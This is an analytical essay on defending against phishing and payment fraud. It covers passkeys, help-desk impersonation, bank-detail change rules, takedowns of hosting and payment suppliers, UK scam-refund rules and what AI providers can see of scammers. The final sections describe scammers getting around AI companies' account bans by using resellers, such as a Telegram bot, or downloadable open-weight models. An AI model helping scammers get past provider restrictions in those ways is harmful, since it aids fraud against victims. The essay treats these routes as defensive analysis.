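These figures are old, and the 96 percent for texted codes would be a poor guide to an attack today. It was high partly because few bulk phishers relayed codes in real time, which software can do for every victim at once. Even when the figures were collected, the rate was only 76 percent for targeted attacks, where attackers made more effort.

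Few of the attacks in the study involved security keys, and the keys' 100 percent success rate against phishing has a margin of error of 28 percentage points. How the keys work is a better reason to trust them than this result.

Extra checks also inconvenience honest users. The first time they faced one, 52 percent failed to sign in, though over 97 percent got into their accounts within a short time.

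### Passkeys in 2026

Shamas (2026) of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, recalls that a little over 100 products were certified for this kind of login in 2016. Ten years later, the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75 percent said they had enabled at least one.

The alliance promotes passkeys and ran the survey online, so respondents may have been more comfortable with technology than average. A passkey protects only the account it was set up for, and it may not fully protect that one, because many sites keep the password as a backup. A fake site can then claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password and a texted code. The real site's owner can prevent this by refusing the weaker login once a customer has a passkey, but customers who lose their devices then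 need another way back in.

### Account recovery and help desks

Every service needs a way to let people back in when they lose a phone or forget a password. If this recovery process accepts weaker proof than the login, attackers will use it instead. In 2018, Google sometimes let people without two-factor authentication recover an account by naming the date they had created it. Honest users found this hard too, as only 13 percent of those checks succeeded. Google therefore asked for several proofs in a row and blocked recovery from suspicious devices and networks.

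An employee who can't log in usually calls the company's help desk. The person who answers has to decide whether the caller is genuine, much as people do when someone calls claiming to be from their bank.

In April 2025, attackers broke into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July that they had used a sophisticated impersonation, posing as a particular person and supplying that person's details, and that a third party was involved. The British press reported that the attackers had tricked an IT help desk into resetting a password. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose around £300 million in profit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to review how their help desks check identity before resetting passwords.

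A passkey would not have helped if the help desk had let the caller register a new one. An LLM agent makes this attack easier, because it can collect an employee's details, speak in a cloned voice and call many companies at once. Before acting on a call, help desks can call back on the number in the personnel file, ask the employee's manager to confirm, or have the employee show ID in person. These checks delay honest employees who are locked out, so companies may want to reserve the strictest ones for accounts that an attacker could use to do the most damage.

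### What happens after a genuine login

Passkeys do not stop attacks that get access without stealing a login. An attacker can offer an app, such as a calendar tool, that asks for permission to read the victim's mail. The victim logs in at the real site with a passkey and clicks "Allow". The attacker can then read the mail through the app. An employer can limit this by letting staff connect only apps it has approved.

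Attackers can also steal a session. After a login, the site gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that proves the user has logged in. Malicious software on the victim's computer can copy the cookie to another machine, where the attacker continues the session. Sites can make stolen cookies less useful by ending sessions sooner, tying them to one device, or asking for the passkey again before an important change.

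Finally, the victim can log in and make the payment themselves. In business email compromise, the clerk who pays a false invoice is authorized to send the money and does so on the real website. A passkey proves who approved the payment, but not that the receiving account belongs to the supplier.

### A rule for changing bank details

Payments need their own rule, which is that no single message or call is enough to change where money goes. A company can apply it like this:

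1. A clerk who receives new bank details enters them as a proposed change. The payment system keeps the old details in force.
2. The clerk calls the supplier on the number already on file.
3. A second employee checks the change independently and approves it from their own account.
4. The system accepts the new details only after both steps, even if the chief executive writes to say the matter is urgent.

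Like a passkey, this rule doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a message is fake, because the clerk has to make the call even if they believe the email. It also takes less effort from staff than applying phishing training does, because suppliers rarely change banks, while they have to judge emails all day.

The second employee helps only if their check is independent. Suppose an attacker can deceive one employee in 20. If two employees check independently, both will be deceived in one case out of 400. If the second approves whatever the first has approved, the chance is still one in 20. Real checks fall in between, because the same convincing story may fool both people. The second employee should therefore look up the supplier's number without relying on the email or the clerk's notes.

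The two approvals must also come from accounts that one attacker can't easily control at the same time. An emailed approval is weak evidence, since someone who has hijacked a manager's mailbox can send it. An approval in the payment system, signed with the manager's passkey, is much harder to fake. The company also has to apply the rule to changes in who can approve, or an attacker could start by adding an approver.

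The rule sometimes delays payment to an honest supplier. It is harder to apply in a business with one employee, or when someone is sending their savings to a person they met online. The sender could ask a relative or their bank to act as the second person, but a scammer who has spent weeks gaining their trust will try to talk them out of it.

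## Cutting off hosting, payments and AI models

Scammers need servers, web domains, a way to receive payments and, increasingly, an AI model. They get most of these from other people, so defenders can put pressure on those suppliers instead of trying to catch every message. How well this works depends on how quickly and cheaply scammers can find another supplier.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

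Defenders first needed to know how much money spam made. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured this by infiltrating Storm, a botnet that advertised an online pharmacy. Storm's operators kept the email text and address lists on a few master servers. Some infected computers, called proxies, passed these on to others, which sent the mail. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which Storm used as proxies. In the email text that passed through these machines, they replaced the pharmacy's links with links to their own copy of its website.

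The copy took no money or card details, so the researchers counted a sale whenever someone reached the purchase page. The workers sent almost 350 million of the altered pharmacy emails in 26 days, and 28 people reached that page, or one per 12.5 million emails. Their orders would have totaled $2,731.88, though some of these people might have given up before paying.

That is about $7.80 per million messages. Spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million, so a merchant who paid that price would have lost a lot of money. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were working for themselves and paid nothing for delivery. The researchers had seen only about 1.5 percent of the botnet and estimated that the whole campaign brought in about $7,000 a day.

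They warned against applying these rates to other spam, which is sensible because the rates are based on 28 sales in one campaign. But if spammers' margins were usually this thin, losing a supplier could put them out of business unless they replaced it quickly.

### The McColo shutdown

Disconnecting infected computers one at a time would have achieved little. Kanich and colleagues estimated that Storm's own spam could infect between 3,500 and 8,500 new ones a day. The servers that controlled the infected computers were a better target, because there were very few servers.

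In November 2008, six major botnets had such servers at McColo, a hosting company in California. Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing, but its two internet providers cut it off on November 11 after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Spam fell worldwide, by about 60 percent according to Spamhaus. Other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 percent, partly because some mail systems counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. McColo then found another connection, and its botnets sent spam again for the few hours it lasted.

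The remaining spam was harder to filter with simple checks. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) studied the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the shutdown, the provider rejected 900,000 messages because they were addressed to people who didn't exist. Afterward it could reject only about 50,000 a day this way. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of the spam.

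*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam began to rise again after two weeks and returned to its old level after four months. Google's researchers thought spammers were building sturdier botnets and running them below capacity to attract less attention. Four months of reduced spam was a good result from disconnecting one company, but defenders could hardly expect so many botnets to depend on a single host again.

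### Three banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the supplier that spammers would find hardest to replace. They followed links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and bought some of the goods. One email advertising Viagra came from the Grum botnet. Its link used a domain registered in Russia and led to a server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

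Spammers could replace most of these links in the chain almost at once. A domain cost less than $1 in bulk, and a thousand hacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. But a shop needs an account with a bank in the Visa or Mastercard network to accept credit cards. Opening one took days or weeks, and few banks wanted this kind of customer. The 76 purchases for which the researchers obtained bank records went through only 13 banks. Three of these banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them.

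Losing a bank was also expensive. Banks commonly hold back 10 percent of a high-risk shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A pharmacy that takes in $1 million a month, with a 180-day hold, ends up with about $600,000 held at its bank, and it can lose that money if the bank closes the account.

### When the card networks acted

Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and companies whose products spammers were counterfeiting began to use the new rules. A company would buy a counterfeit from a shop to find out which bank handled the payment, then complain to the card network. The network told the bank to deal with the shop or face fines.

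In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the effect by placing orders over two years with 40 sales organizations, each of which ran many websites. Whenever an organization stopped using a bank account, the researchers recorded how it handled their next order.

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, pharmacies (32 accounts) | Complaint, software (16 accounts) |
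|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Paid through another bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. But pharmacies that received a complaint were no more likely to stop selling than those that changed accounts for other reasons. Software sellers that received a complaint stopped selling more often, though the 38 percent that stopped represents only six accounts.

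Better evidence of the damage comes from the counterfeit software sellers. One announced in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. Someone on a Russian-language forum soon reported that all the programs selling counterfeit software had closed. McCoy and colleagues credit one large software company, which pursued every new account the sellers opened, so that no bank had a reason to take them on.

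Some sellers found ways around the complaints. Two stopped offering the complaining company's software and kept their banks. Pharmacies began to label their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and the share with the correct label fell from nearly 90 percent in 2010 to about 30 percent two years later. Some pharmacies asked new customers for photo ID to keep out investigators, but this also put off real customers, and one advertiser said only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Another wrote that Visa was doing them severe damage.

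Many sellers therefore survived, but losing customers and using riskier bank accounts hurt them considerably. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that pressure on payments also hurt services that rent out attacks on websites.

### When victims send the money themselves

Many of today's frauds don't need a card merchant because the victim sends a bank transfer or cryptocurrency. This removes some of the advantages defenders had against illegal pharmacies. The receiving bank doesn't hold back part of the money for months, so a scammer can move it on within minutes. Few banks would serve an illegal pharmacy, but almost every bank has ordinary customers whom a scammer can pay, recruit or deceive into lending their accounts, as in the Missouri case.

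Defenders can still do something like a test purchase. The fake victims that Herley suggested for wasting scammers' time could also ask where to send the money, and defenders could then report that account to its bank. If the bank acts promptly, the scammer loses the account before it brings in any money.

Cryptocurrency is harder to block, because anyone can create a wallet for free and no bank can close it. When pill and software sellers lost their card accounts around 2012, some tried Bitcoin and other alternatives, apparently without success. McCoy and colleagues point out that such payments work only if customers know how to make them and are willing to bother. Romance-baiting scammers solve this by patiently teaching each victim to buy cryptocurrency. Its unfamiliarity therefore protected people partly because scammers could teach only so many of them, whereas an LLM agent can teach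 thousands at once. The bank or the cryptocurrency exchange can still stop the payment when the victim moves ordinary money from one to the other.

### Making banks repay victims

Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, normally up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026).

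The rule gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments and close scammers' accounts, though it takes nothing from the scammer directly. Charging the receiving bank is particularly useful because that bank accepted the account holder as a customer and can see money arrive from strangers and leave at once. In the card networks, a merchant's bank was already liable for refunds in much the same way.

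Banks can also use Confirmation of Payee, a service mentioned in the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP fraud data*, to check whether the name the payer enters matches the name on the account. This can reveal that a supplier's "new account" belongs to a stranger, but a scammer can tell the victim which name to enter and invent a reason for it. UK law also gives banks more time to process payments they suspect, according to Grant Thornton's *Balancing risk and trust*. A delay gives the victim a chance to talk to someone else, though a scammer with an LLM agent can keep reassuring the victim throughout.

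An evaluation commissioned by the regulator found that the repayment rule reduced fraud. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* puts the drop in losses over Faster Payments, a UK system for near-instant transfers, at about 21 percent, or £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams and that the banks with the most fraud beforehand improved the most. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) notes that the rule wasn't the only reason banks strengthened their controls.

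Yet UK Finance (2026), which represents the banks, recorded £576.4 million in APP losses for 2025, up 19 percent. Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

Both sets of figures can be right. UK Finance also counts international payments and the losses of larger companies, which the rule doesn't cover. Scammers may have moved to payments outside the rule, just as phone scammers could turn to texts when phone companies began to sign calls. People who expect a refund may also be more likely to report a scam. The evaluation covered only the rule's first year, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted into 2026. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that UK Finance blames AI for lowering the "barrier for entry" to fraud, but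 a rising total is weak evidence for any particular cause.

### Who should pay

Repaying victims could create moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the loss. The Payment Systems Regulator saw no sign of this in the first nine months, when banks rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had been too careless. The drop in the number of scams is more reassuring, since the rejection rate depends on how strictly banks judge their customers. Customers can also invent a scam to get a refund, for instance by sending money to an accomplice.

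Banks objected to the cost, and the regulator cut the planned refund limit from £415,000 to £85,000 after parts of the industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the evaluation found no evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market. Honest customers also suffer if a bank considers them risky and delays their payments or refuses them an account.

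UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that repayment helps victims but doesn't stop fraud, and calls for tougher duties on online platforms. In the first half of 2026, 58 percent of APP cases began on online platforms and 16 percent on phone networks, and each group accounted for a third of the losses. The banks obviously want others to share the cost of repayment, but the argument for charging the receiving bank also applies to platforms, because a platform that earns money from scam advertisements has less reason to check its advertisers if banks cover the losses.

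Other countries have gone further. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, can make a phone company repay a phishing victim if the bank took its required precautions but the phone company did not. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in 2025, covers phone companies and digital platforms as well as banks. The Australian National Audit Office found that the Treasury still had to develop plans for evaluating the framework, so it may be a while before anyone knows how well it works. In Britain, the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* schedules a formal consultation in December 2026 on the regulator's own rules.

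### What AI companies can see

Scammers who use a commercial AI model depend on a new kind of supplier, the model's provider. It can close their accounts, and it has information that a mail provider lacks.

| Evidence | Mail provider | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The message | The version the scammer sends | Drafts, if the scammer writes them with the model |
| The scammer's instructions | No | Yes |
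| Chats on other services | No | Yes, if the scammer pastes them in |
| History of the sending address | Yes | No |
| Recipients' spam reports | Yes | No |

The pasted chats are especially useful evidence. When workers in the scam compounds had ChatGPT draft replies from a chat history, OpenAI could see the text of a conversation that may have been encrypted, and possibly the account number where the victim should send money. OpenAI could warn the bank before closing the scammer's ChatGPT account.

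OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, apparently run from Cambodia, that wrote and translated messages offering high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. People who accepted the offers later had to pay to collect their supposed earnings. OpenAI banned the accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users that offered several AI models to romance scammers. The bot advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence.

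Such reports show that AI companies catch some scammers, but not what share they catch, because the companies choose which cases to publish. When scammers use a model through a reseller, as with the Telegram bot, the AI company may see only the reseller's account. If it bans that account, the reseller can open another without the scammers having to do anything.

Many requests also look harmless. A request to translate a friendly message may come from a scammer or from someone in a real relationship. In the romance-baiting study, none of the three moderation tools recognized the conversations as scams. An AI company could instead look for an account that handles dozens of romances at once, but this might also flag a novelist or a dating coach. The company must also avoid banning people who paste in a suspicious message to ask whether it is genuine. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people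 used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams.

### Why money is harder to replace than a model

A scammer who loses access to ChatGPT or Claude can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

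Neither figure measures skill at deceiving people, but even a much longer gap would hardly matter for most scams, because scammers don't need the newest model. The agent in the romance-baiting experiment ran mainly on a model from early 2025. The Braunschweig phishing emails came from small open models, which nobody can take back once scammers have downloaded them.

Attackers already get around restrictions on commercial AI models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency was describing hacking, but scammers can get models in the same ways.

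A ban may still force a scammer to pay a reseller, who could cheat them, or to rent powerful computers to run a large open model. The company that rents out the computers is then another supplier that defenders can approach. But these costs are small compared with what a successful fraud brings in. If switching models doubled the cost of a personalized email from 3 to 6 cents, a scammer who sends 10,000 of them would spend another $300. A bank can deprive the scammer of far more than that by freezing one account before it is emptied.

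A model is also easier to replace than a bank account because it is a file that anyone can copy perfectly and run without anyone else's cooperation. A bank account exists only in the bank's records, so the bank decides who can open one and can refuse to pay out money even after a victim has sent it. A scammer can use an LLM agent to recruit account holders, but still loses one each time a bank freezes an account.
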